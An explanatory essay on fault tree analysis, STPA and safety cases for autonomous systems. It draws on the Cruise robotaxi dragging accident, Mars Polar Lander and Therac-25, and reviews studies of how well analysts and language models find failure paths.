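Suppose a drone has a main computer, a back-up and a switch between them. If the switch fails first, the drone is lost when the main computer fails, but if the main computer fails first, the back-up is already in control and the switch no longer matters. If each failure has a probability of 10⁻³ per flight, an ordinary AND gate gives 10⁻⁶ because it ignores their order. Only one order is dangerous, so at constant failure rates the correct figure is about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

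Engineers usually evaluate such a tree by converting it into a *Markov chain*, a model that lists the possible states of the system and the rates at which it moves between them. A system of twenty parts, each either working or failed, has more than a million states, even if the model doesn't record the order in which parts fail.

A standard dynamic fault tree would still not have represented the lander's problem directly. The basic events in such a tree are permanent failures, but the leg signal was dangerous because it had stopped. An analyst could define the basic event as "signal starts and ends before 40 m", but only someone who already suspected the problem would do so.

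### The Cruise pullover

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while pulling over.

Cruise (2024) filed a report on the accident by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined the company's dealings with regulators and left the safety of the cars to others. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes separately. In Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the two reports are combined into one timeline:

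| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | Predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian suggest a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane; immediate braking would avoid contact |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and classifies the collision as a side impact |
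| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car was manoeuvring to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name.

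According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response to a collision from characteristics such as the other road users involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity. In many cases it pulled over, and in others it stayed where it was. The following reconstruction starts from a top-level requirement that the car shall not move while a person is under it:

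```
Car drags a person who is under it
└─ AND
   ├─ P: a collision leaves a person under the car
   ├─ software selects a pullover
   │  └─ O: software misjudges where the person is
   └─ nothing prevents the car from moving off
      └─ AND
         ├─ O: software misjudges where the person is
         └─ R: car may move without waiting for remote staff
```

The minimal cut set is {P, O, R}. O appears twice in the tree because the same mistake led the software to choose a pullover and kept it from detecting that anyone was in danger. The software made this mistake partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view of the impact area. A map error also helped set the car moving, but the tree omits it because the published accounts don't show whether the car would have stayed still with a correct map.

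An analyst who began with "the vehicle shall not hit a pedestrian" would have had no reason to draw any of this, since that tree ends at the impact. With the right top event, the analyst would examine the gate where the software selects a pullover. The design already included staying still as a response, so someone had presumably recognised that moving could be wrong. The analyst would then ask what false information could lead the software to choose movement anyway.

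The wording of P also affects which collisions the tree covers. Cruise said the problem could arise with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. But remote staff saw the pedestrian on the bonnet before the car ran over her, so a branch limited to people already on the ground might not have covered this collision.

Cruise employees used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. After the accident, the company spent about three weeks on driving data and simulations and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 recalled cars had each driven 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

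The pullover also shows how a remedy in one tree can create a path to harm in another. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked streets. Pulling over promptly after a collision removes a cause from the tree for "the fleet shall not obstruct traffic" but adds one to the tree for dragging a person. Someone has to compare the two trees to notice this.

### STPA, step by step

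Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA to find hazards of this kind. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, divides the method into four steps.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, here injury to people and obstruction of emergency services. They then identify hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. One hazard is the car moving while a person is under it, and another is the car standing in a live traffic lane. Both are on the same list from the start, so the conflict between them is easier to see than in two separate fault trees.

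**Control structure.** Next, the analysts draw who or what controls what, with commands going down and information coming back up:

```
Remote assistance staff
   │ instructions             ▲ video and sound
   ▼                          │
Driving software
   │ steer, brake, drive      ▲ cameras, lidar, wheel speeds
   ▼                          │
Car, road and people nearby
```

Every controller has a *process model*, which is its representation of what it controls. The Cruise software's process model included a side impact but not a person under the car.

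**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask how it could lead to a hazard in four ways. For "pull over after a collision", the answers might be:

| How the command goes wrong | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Car with slight damage stays in a live traffic lane |
| Given when it shouldn't be | Car pulls over with a person underneath |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Car pulls over before remote staff have seen the collision |
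| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Car keeps moving after a wheel meets unexplained resistance |

The last three happened in San Francisco. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the pullover was already under way. The car came to rest five seconds after its wheel began to spin.

The analysts then write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. The process model might be wrong because the lidar's view is blocked. Useful feedback might go unused. For example, one of the Cruise car's cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify them. The rule for pulling over might be unsafe even if the process model is correct, for example because the rule doesn't allow for delays in the video link.

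These scenarios lead to requirements for what a car should do after a collision. Koopman recommends that it locate everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. Waiting for staff helps only if they give a reliable account. In this case, an operator saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet Cruise's incident team at first rated the accident as minor because remote staff had described it that way.

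STPA still relies on someone thinking of a person under the car. Its four questions make that more likely, but applying them to a known accident doesn't prove that they would have worked beforehand, which only experiments can test. The method also gives no probabilities, so analysts can't use it to distinguish a problem that recurs every 10 million miles from one that recurs every 100 million.

### Are chains of failures the wrong model?

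In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argues that safety engineers rely on an outdated model of accidents, in which one failure leads to the next until harm results. That model suited machines whose accidents came from broken parts. In a complex system with a lot of software, an accident can result from interactions between parts that all meet their specifications, so making each part more reliable doesn't necessarily make the system safer. Mars Polar Lander is one of her examples.

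She also objects that chains of events are partly arbitrary. Investigators can start their account of the Cruise accident with the Nissan, the blocked lidar view or the decision to let the car move on its own, and each starting point suggests a different party to blame. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan. Koopman considers this true but too narrow, because a driverless car has to cope with other people's mistakes.

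Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. An accident occurs when the people and devices that control a system, including managers and regulators, fail to enforce the limits that keep it safe.

Defenders of fault trees can answer part of this criticism. A top event can describe behaviour, such as "car moves while a person is under it", and basic events don't have to be failures. Vesely and colleagues already included command faults in 1981, and neither of the two trees above contains a broken part. Leveson is largely criticising a habit of filling trees with hardware failures.

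Fault trees work less well for organisational causes. JPL had asked the project for a lander at roughly half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier mission. Many developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many key technical areas depended on a single person. The review board judged that these conditions led to a breakdown in communication between groups. But long hours are neither necessary nor sufficient for a missing line in a specification, so the rules for building a fault tree exclude them. An analyst could add the event "sensor team doesn't report the test result", but not the pressure that made this and many other errors more likely.

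A Bayesian network could represent that pressure as a parent of several errors, although hardly anyone would have the data to quantify it.

### Feedback

A fault tree branches downwards and can't loop back, so an event can't be among its own causes. Control systems work in loops. Suppose a drone measures its height error once per step and corrects by 1.2 times the measured error. If the measurement is current, each error is −0.2 times the previous one:

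eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − 1.2eₙ = −0.2eₙ

A drone that starts 1 m too high is 0.2 m too low after one step and 4 cm too high after two. Now suppose that each measurement arrives one step late:

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − 1.2eₙ₋₁

After two steps with an error of 1 m, the errors are now −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91 m. The swings keep growing until the drone hits something. Neither the correction nor the delay is a fault by itself, and the drone would settle despite the same delay if the correction were 0.5 times the error.

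An analyst can write "correction too strong for the delay" under "drone loses control of its height" in the tree, but needs control theory or simulation to discover that 1.2 is too strong. Mars Polar Lander also had unresolved questions of this type. The review board listed loss of control through dynamic effects among the plausible failure modes and found the analysis of control stability inadequate. STPA's control structure shows the loop and prompts the analyst to ask what happens if feedback is late, but, like the fault tree, it doesn't calculate the answer.

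### Outside the operational design domain

As with the car that keeps driving itself in snow, the words "within its operational design domain" in the top event leave out some of the risk, possibly most of it. Suppose a car spends 99.9% of its time within its domain, where it causes serious harm at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 0.1% outside it, where the rate is 10⁻³. The overall rate is

0.999 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

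which is 11 times the figure from the tree. The remedy is to drop the qualification from the top event, or to draw a second tree for harm outside the domain.

A fault tree for a spacecraft landing leaves out dangerous terrain if the analysts assume a suitable site. For Mars Polar Lander, that assumption would have excluded slopes of more than 10 degrees and rocks higher than 30 cm, which JPL's review board included among the conditions the lander might not have survived.

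Defining a domain by roads, weather and speeds can also leave out unusual situations that arise within it. The Cruise car was on an ordinary city street, below the speed limit, when a person was thrown into its path from the next lane, which could happen on any such street.

### Deliberate attack

An attacker can make two failures coincide, or wait for one to occur by chance and then cause the other. If a drone's back-up link fails once a month and an attacker can tell when it is down, the probability that both links fail on a particular day is a poor measure of the risk.

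*Attack trees*, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, use AND and OR gates to break down an attacker's goal. An analyst can give each item at the bottom of the tree a cost instead of a probability. The attacker has to pay for every input of an AND gate but only for the cheapest input of an OR gate.

For the drone with two barriers and one airspace database, suppose it costs an attacker $15,000 to corrupt the planner, $30,000 to corrupt the geofence and $20,000 to falsify the database. The cheapest way to defeat both barriers is to falsify the database, for $20,000. If the geofence gets its own data source, which also costs $20,000 to falsify, the attacker has to defeat the barriers separately. The cheapest way is then to corrupt the planner and falsify the geofence's data, for $35,000. This change made an accidental violation more than 80 times less likely, but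 it raises the cost of the cheapest attack by only 75%. If one stolen password opens both data sources, the change gives no protection against an attacker who has that password.

*Attack-fault trees* combine accidental failures and attacks in one diagram. Kumar and Stoelinga (2017) give accidental events failure rates and attack steps a cost, a duration and a probability of success, then use simulation to estimate quantities such as the probability of the top event within a given time. The combined tree captures mixed paths, such as an attacker disabling a back-up and waiting for the main unit to fail. The figures for attack steps come mostly from expert judgement and can change as soon as someone publishes a new technique.

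### Aviation's companion analyses

Civil aviation has long treated the fault tree as one analysis among several. SAE International's ARP4761A (2023), the recommended practice for assessing the safety of civil aircraft, calls for three kinds of *common cause analysis* to check whether events that the tree treats as independent really are:

- *Zonal safety analysis* looks at what is installed close together, such as a hydraulic pipe that could leak onto the wiring of two computers.
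- *Particular risks analysis* takes external or unusual events, such as a bird strike, a fire or a burst tyre, and traces everything they could damage.
- *Common mode analysis* examines the AND gates and asks whether the inputs share a design, a supplier, a maintenance procedure or a data source.

In 1989, fragments from a burst engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10. A fault tree that put the three systems under one AND gate and treated their failures as independent would have given a tiny probability of losing all three. But their pipes ran close together in the tail, so one burst engine could damage them all.

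ARP4761A also describes *cascading effects analysis*, which starts from one failure and follows it through every system it affects, including the crew's workload. Loss of a power supply on an automated aircraft might stop a camera, reset a clock and trigger a dozen alerts at once. These effects could be dangerous together even if each is minor in its own system's fault tree.

For Mars Polar Lander, analysts would have had to start such a trace with the legs unfolding, a planned event in which nothing had failed.

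## How well do analysts and language models find the paths in practice?

The experts who examined Mars Polar Lander listed the right event but missed the path that probably destroyed the spacecraft. Researchers cannot easily measure how often analysts miss a path, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a real vehicle can fail. They therefore compare an analysis with a substitute for that list, such as another team's tree, the combined findings of several groups, or the records of experienced engineers. This comparison cannot reveal a cause that is missing from both the analysis and the substitute.

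### Several teams, one system

In a reliability benchmark exercise in the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave several teams the same reactor feedwater system to analyse, to find out how much the results depended on the analyst.

Two teams can get different results because they draw different trees or use different failure data. An organiser can separate these effects by giving all the teams the same data, and then the same tree. The tree can matter more than the data. In the drone example, a team that traces both barriers to the airspace database gets 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. A team that uses the same data but stops at "planner fails" and "geofence fails" gets 10⁻⁶, about 100 times less. If both teams draw the full tree but one doubles every probability, its result is about twice the other's.

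VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland, has described its model for a later benchmark, in which participants share and compare models of a simplified boiling-water reactor. Every safety system in the plant except the reactor protection system has a single train of equipment. This presumably keeps the comparison focused on how each team models the protection system.

Such exercises measure agreement rather than correctness. Teams that all work from the same drawings may all miss the database's update job if the drawings omit it. But comparison still exposes some errors, as it did when Pai re-examined the published tree for the airport sign detector.

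### An experiment with 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. The 21 participants at the University of Stuttgart were 16 master's and five bachelor's students, with some background in embedded software but little in safety analysis. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of seven.

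Each group used each technique once, on a different system each time:

| System | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door control | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Group A | Group C | Group B |

This design prevents a strong group or an easy system from giving one technique an advantage throughout. The students had two hours of training in each technique, then up to two hours to write safety requirements for the system's software. At the end of each session, the group merged its members' findings into one list.

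Abdulkhaleq and Wagner scored the lists in two ways. *Recall* is the number of requirements found with one technique, divided by the total found with all three. *Coverage* is the same fraction for types of requirement, such as those that concern a missing input or a wrong output. The averages were as follows:

| Technique | Recall | Coverage | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.400 | 88 |
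| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.633 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.700 | 116 |

All three differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.044. STPA users also took significantly longer than users of the other two techniques. But they still found more requirements per minute, because they found nearly twice as many as fault tree users in about a third more time. The students rated the three techniques as about equally easy to understand and use.

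The study had 21 participants, but each group produced one list per session, so every average for recall and coverage comes from only three lists. The recall figures add up to exactly 1. If two techniques had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total, the sum would be greater than 1. So either the lists never overlapped or the total included duplicates. In both cases, recall measures a technique's share of all the requirements written down, not the fraction of real hazards it found, so a longer STPA list automatically lowers the score for fault trees.

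The coverage measure may also favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which includes missing feedback. Students who had just learned to look for missing feedback were more likely to write it down.

Students are a reasonable choice for comparing how well beginners apply a technique after brief training, but their results are less informative about engineers who have drawn fault trees for ten years and know which power supplies tend to be shared. Professionals might also do better with FMEA or STPA, so their experience could narrow the gap or widen it. The task matters too, because fault trees are particularly good at showing combinations of failures, and scoring a list of software requirements doesn't measure whether someone found a minimal cut set.

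Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with civil aviation's assessment process on an aircraft wheel brake. STPA identified hazards that the aviation process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. This result agrees with the experiment, but it isn't independent evidence because Leveson developed STPA and took part in the comparison.

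### Trees generated from system models

Engineers increasingly describe a vehicle in a formal model that lists its components and the signals between them. If they also specify how each component fails and how it passes on a wrong input, software can generate the fault tree. The software doesn't omit connections in the model, as a tired analyst might, and it can regenerate the tree whenever the design changes.

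Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann (2021), in *ALFRED*, show what a *component fault tree* can miss. In this kind of tree, each component has its own small tree, and failures pass between components through *ports*, the points where the model shows data going in or out. Their example is a radio-controlled car whose emergency brake uses two ultrasonic sensors to look for obstacles. Software on a microcontroller brakes if either sensor detects one. The battery and the microcontroller have no ports because they exchange no data with the other parts in the model. A tree that follows only the ports therefore leaves out both, although the sensors need the battery and the braking software runs on the microcontroller.

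If both sensors should see the same obstacle, their failures belong under an AND gate. With U₁ and U₂ for the sensor failures and B for a battery failure that disables both sensors, the complete expression is

(U₁ + B) · (U₂ + B) = B + U₁ · U₂

The port-based tree contains only U₁ · U₂, so the single point of failure is missing.

Höfig and colleagues solve this by letting the analyst draw extra dependency links, for example from a sensor to the battery. The software then adds every battery failure as a possible cause of every sensor failure. This is deliberately pessimistic, since it includes cases such as a dead battery causing a false obstacle report, which could hardly happen.

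The analyst still has to know where to draw the links. Höfig and colleagues left out the links from the battery to the engine and steering because a car without power would stop, which is harmless if the top event is loss of emergency braking. If the requirement were that the car shall not block the road, those links would belong in the tree.

Andersson's generated trees for Scania trucks have similar gaps. They agreed with his hand-drawn trees, but he had drawn those from the same requirements, so the match shows that the program worked but can't show whether the requirements were complete. Magnus Selldén, a Scania employee, helped create a separate tree for the fuel gauge from knowledge of the system. That tree included the same central parts as the generated one but broke down two control units that the generated tree treated as single events. The generated tree went deeper into low-level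 software and hardware. Andersson attributes the differences mostly to what each tree's author considered important.

The generated trees also leave out *cascade failures*, in which one broken part damages another, such as when a broken resistor sends too much current through its neighbour. This makes the system look safer than it is. The program also misses error handling that appears only in the wording of a requirement, such as a rule that the driver gets a warning when a sensor value is implausible. That omission makes the system look more dangerous than it is.

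More detailed models would fix some of these gaps. But software can't derive a path through something missing from the model, and vehicle models rarely include the garage that replaces the windscreen or the instruction for labellers to ignore seated pedestrians.

### Language models and the choice of integrity level

A language model could propose causes that go beyond the parts in a system model, such as a misaligned camera after a windscreen replacement, because it has learned about such repairs from its training text. Researchers have tested language models on several stages of the analysis, including the hazard analysis that comes before the fault tree.

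Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 records from industrial hazard analyses under ISO 26262 and used 1,000 of them to test nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every record concerns the same malfunction, unintended acceleration, in a different situation. The model receives details such as the road, weather and speeds, along with three worked examples. It then describes the hazardous event, identifies who is at risk, and rates the exposure, severity and controllability that determine the ASIL.

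The models nearly always identified the people at risk. GPT-5.5 scored 0.978 out of 1 when another language model compared its answers with those of the experts. But the best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was only 0.200. The models tended to leave out details such as a slippery road or poor visibility.

Some of that low score may come from the test itself. In one published example, the experts describe a car on a downhill road, and Wu and colleagues criticise the model for leaving this out. The scenario printed with the example includes an urban road but no slope. The model did make a mistake in calling the road straight, which isn't in the scenario either.

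Ratings were a greater problem. Wu and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each level, which is high only if a model finds most cases at that level and rarely assigns the level wrongly. They then averaged the scores, counting rare levels as much as common ones. GPT-5.5 had the best average for the ASIL, at 0.261. A few simple rules based on speed, distance and road type scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. For controllability, the rules scored better than 13 of the 18.

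The models wrongly graded hazards as QM much more often when they were asked to write out their reasoning first. ISO 26262 gives this grade, short for quality management, to hazards that need no ASIL. With worked examples alone, the models wrongly assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that the experts had rated A, B or C, compared with 41.0% with written reasoning. For level C, the highest in the data, the error rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. According to Andersson, a system with hazards at level C or D needs a fault tree to comply with ISO 26262, so an engineer who accepted the wrong grade might never draw one.

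The test measures the models' agreement with experts on a single malfunction, so it doesn't show how well they would analyze others, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. Two engineers reviewed each record and agreed on about 90% of the entries before resolving their disagreements. They were reviewing existing records, so engineers who rated the same situations from scratch might agree less often.

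### Language models that draft fault trees

Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024), in *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, explored whether openly available language models could draft a fault tree for a lidar malfunction. Those models are now several generations old. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the easier task of using an existing fault tree to diagnose a fault in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. In a few cases, models misread the tree's structure or misjudged its gates, and such errors would also matter when drafting a tree.

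It is hard to score a drafted tree. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) asks whether leaving out a basic event is worse than choosing the wrong gate, and argues that the location of an error may matter as much as its type. The drone tree supports this. The following table shows what one mistake does to the calculated probability of entering restricted airspace:

| Mistake in the tree | Calculated probability | Effect |
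|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | – |
| Geofence failure missing | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% too low |
| Stale database missing | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | about 100 times too low |
| Stale database entered under two names | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | more than 80 times too low |
| OR gate at the top instead of AND | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | about 21 times too high |

A score that counts missing events would treat the second and third rows as equally bad.

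*Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the minimal cut sets of a drafted tree with those of an expert's reference tree. Trees that look different but have the same logic have the same minimal cut sets. The comparison gives *precision*, the share of the draft's cut sets that are in the reference tree, and *recall*, the share of the reference tree's cut sets that are in the draft.

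Suppose a language model drafts the drone tree and calls the stale database "outdated map" in the planner's branch (S₁) and "old zone data" in the geofence's branch (S₂). These count as separate events, so the draft's cut sets are {P, G}, {P, S₂}, {S₁, G} and {S₁, S₂}. The reference tree has {S} and {P, G}. Only {P, G} matches, so precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/2. The draft includes every relevant cause but has no cut set with one member, so an engineer looking for one would miss the stale database.

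Kim and colleagues, who work mostly at Idaho National Laboratory on nuclear reactors, say that drafting a fault tree in one step is known to produce inconsistent names, among other problems. Their software first has a language model extract the system's functions, components and connections from documents, then standardises the names. An analyst checks the result before fixed rules convert it into gates. The language model must select failure modes, such as "pump fails to start", from a list compiled from earlier fault trees. This prevents fanciful entries but also excludes new ones. A list compiled from fault trees for pumps and valves would not contain "software keeps the record after the signal ends", the event that led to the loss of Mars Polar Lander.

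In *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, Shentu and Trapp (2026) use a language model only to suggest further causes for an existing fault tree, and apply this approach to a lane-keeping system. The analyst stays in charge of the analysis, including the gates. The approach addresses the most dangerous mistake in the table, a missing shared cause. To measure its value, researchers would need to have similar analysts work with and without the suggestions, and record the useful additions and the time spent rejecting poor ones.

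### Language models and STPA

Language models can also draft the tables and scenarios of an STPA. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates four entries for each control action, one for each way it could be unsafe. The model must fill in every entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one by accident. But the model also writes the list of controllers and their actions, and if it omits the remote assistance staff, the tool creates no entries for them.

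With models from five vendors, the tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. A long list may still be incomplete, and lists are hard to compare because models word the same hazard differently. An early version of the tool compared labels and reported total disagreement between models that had only used different names for the same controllers. A later version compared shared words, but its match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points lower than those from comparing meanings.

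Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design and checked how many of its 29 safety principles the analysis recovered. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, while a weaker pair of models recovered 15. The stronger pair clearly did better, but software scored the results by searching for certain phrases, and the principles came from the tool's developers. The test therefore doesn't show how many hazards both pairs missed.

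In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a language model generated 50 loss scenarios, the causal scenarios of STPA's last step. The study reports only a small number of incorrect or useless outputs. Annotators judged all 22 scenarios linked to hazards outside the standard set to be correct and useful. This is encouraging evidence that a language model can add to a list of scenarios, but it provides little evidence about what the list was missing, since the annotators could judge only the scenarios they read.

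### Would the tree have predicted the accident?

None of these studies compares fault trees drawn before an autonomous system entered service with the accidents it later had. The Mars Polar Lander review comes close, but it is a single case. It also shows that such a comparison would be hard to score. The experts had listed the event but hadn't identified its causes, and only a lenient judge would count that as predicting the loss.

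Google applied STPA to the reliability of its own services. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is a more practical test than counting requirements, but it relies on a judgement made after the incidents, when it is easier to see which defects mattered.

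A fairer test would start with a tree archived before deployment. After each accident, people who hadn't drawn the tree would check whether it contained the path in enough detail for an engineer to have acted on it. Researchers would also have to count the paths that engineers removed because of the tree, since counting accidents alone would be misleading. Suppose a system has 100 equally likely paths to a collision, and engineers eliminate the 90 that analysts find. Every later collision comes from the ten paths the analysts missed, so the tree appears to have predicted nothing, although it prevented 90% of the collisions.

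## When does a fault tree strengthen a safety argument, and when does it weaken it?

Someone has to decide whether a system may enter service before it has an accident record. At that stage, a fault tree is useful mainly as part of the safety case. With the drone's tree, for example, an engineer can argue as follows:

1. The tree contains every cause that matters.
2. Its gates combine those causes correctly.
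3. The basic events are no more likely than the tree assumes.
4. The drone in use matches the one in the tree and flies in the same conditions.
5. Therefore, the probability of the top event is at most the sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets.

For minimal cut sets C₁ to Cₙ, the conclusion is

P(top event) ≤ P(C₁) + P(C₂) + … + P(Cₙ)

Multiplying probabilities within a cut set is valid only if the events are independent. With the take-off check for old data, the drone has two cut sets, each with a probability of about 10⁻⁶ per flight, so it should enter restricted airspace on at most about two flights in a million.

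If the first premise is false, the engineer has to add a term u for the probability of reaching the top event by a path outside the tree. Flight records limit u only loosely. After 30,000 flights without a violation, the engineer can be 95% confident that the total probability is below about 3/30,000, or 10⁻⁴. The much stronger claim of 2 × 10⁻⁶ depends on a separate argument that the tree omits nothing important.

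Each premise needs its own evidence:

| Premise | Suitable evidence | Earlier example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causes are complete | Second analysis by another method, incident records | Mars Polar Lander's experts didn't look below "premature touchdown signal" |
| Gates are right | Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause basic events and watch the result | One published tree required five different sensors to fail together |
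| Probabilities are valid | Tests on independent samples from real operating conditions | Glare hid an airport sign in all twelve images |
| Tree matches the system | Control of design changes, monitoring in service | DroneResponse stopped checking airspace data continuously |

The hardest thing to show about a fault tree is that it is complete. Two teams can roughly estimate the total number of failure paths by listing them separately and comparing their lists. If one team finds 20 paths, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, they have found 23 different paths. The standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, which suggests that neither team found two of them. The formula assumes that all paths are equally easy to find and that the teams' omissions are unrelated. Some paths are hard for everyone to find, so the true total is probably higher.

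Doubt about the tree can matter more than the probability it gives. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the drone's tree is sound, and believe that the true probability is 10⁻⁴ if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be

0.95 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 6.9 × 10⁻⁶

Most of the overall estimate comes from the possibility that the tree is wrong. Even if the tree's own figure were a hundred times smaller, the overall estimate would fall only to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) makes the general form of this argument.

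### The tree in a safety case diagram

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where *goals* are claims, *strategies* explain how narrower claims support a broader one, and *solutions* are the evidence at the bottom.

A fault tree can help engineers decide which goals a safety argument needs. Daniella Tola and Peter Gorm Larsen use one this way for a self-driving combine harvester, in a paper in *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop*, edited by Fitzgerald, Oda and Macedo (2021). They trace a collision to an obscured camera or a weakened lidar signal, and trace those to heavy rain and dense fog. They then write safety goals and look for evidence in *co-simulation*, which runs separate models of the software, electronics and mechanics together. Simulation is useful here because engineers can't schedule fog for a field test, and it would be unethical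 to put live animals in front of the machine. But the process doesn't yet include a way to show that the simulation results are valid.

The tree can also serve as evidence for a goal. In that case, the diagram needs a branch that supports the tree itself, as in this invented example:

```
Goal: drone enters restricted airspace on at most 1 flight in 100,000
├─ Context: current software, approved flying areas
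└─ Strategy: argue over the minimal cut sets of the fault tree
   ├─ Goal: stale data gets past the check on at most 1 flight in 1,000,000
   │  └─ Solution: update logs, tests with deliberately old data
   ├─ Goal: planner and geofence both fail on at most 1 flight in 1,000,000
   │  └─ Solution: test results for each, review of shared parts
   └─ Goal: the tree is adequate
      ├─ Solution: second analysis with STPA
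      ├─ Solution: fault injection in a simulator
      └─ Solution: review of every change since the analysis
```

The top goal allows ten violations per million flights, and the two cut sets account for two. That leaves eight for paths that the tree omits. Supporting the allowance of eight with flight records alone would take about 375,000 flights without a violation.

### New paths and false assurance

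When the analyst discovered that both of the drone's barriers read the same database, the calculated probability rose about a hundredfold. The claim of 10⁻⁶ was no longer supported, although the drone was no more dangerous than before. Engineers should trust the claim less until they address this shared dependence. Once they add and test the take-off check, the calculated probability is twice the original figure but deserves more trust, because the original ignored the database.

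Finding a missed failure path may also cast doubt on the rest of the tree. An analyst who missed the database by stopping at "planner fails" may have stopped too early in other branches, so closing that one path doesn't fully restore confidence in the tree.

An unsound tree is more harmful, because it makes people more confident without giving them a good reason. Whether a reassuring result is evidence of safety depends on how often an unsafe system would get the same result. Suppose an assessor is initially 80% confident that a machine is safe, and that a careful analysis reassures for 95% of safe machines and 20% of unsafe ones. After a reassuring result, the assessor's confidence should be

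(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.95

If a fault tree leaves out the most dangerous part of the machine, a reassuring result may be just as likely for an unsafe machine as for a safe one. If so, an assessor who was 80% confident that the machine was safe before the analysis should still be 80% confident after it.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that treated patients with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuit depositions, letters and regulators' documents.

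An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation and independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. A single programmer had developed that software over several years, partly from code for an older machine.

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysis made three assumptions:

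- Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis excluded any that remained.
- Software doesn't degrade through wear or copying.
- Computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances, such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

The tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, and the report justified neither number. Under the stated assumptions, both apparently covered only hardware failures. But a reader who saw these events in the tree could easily have concluded that AECL had assessed the software.

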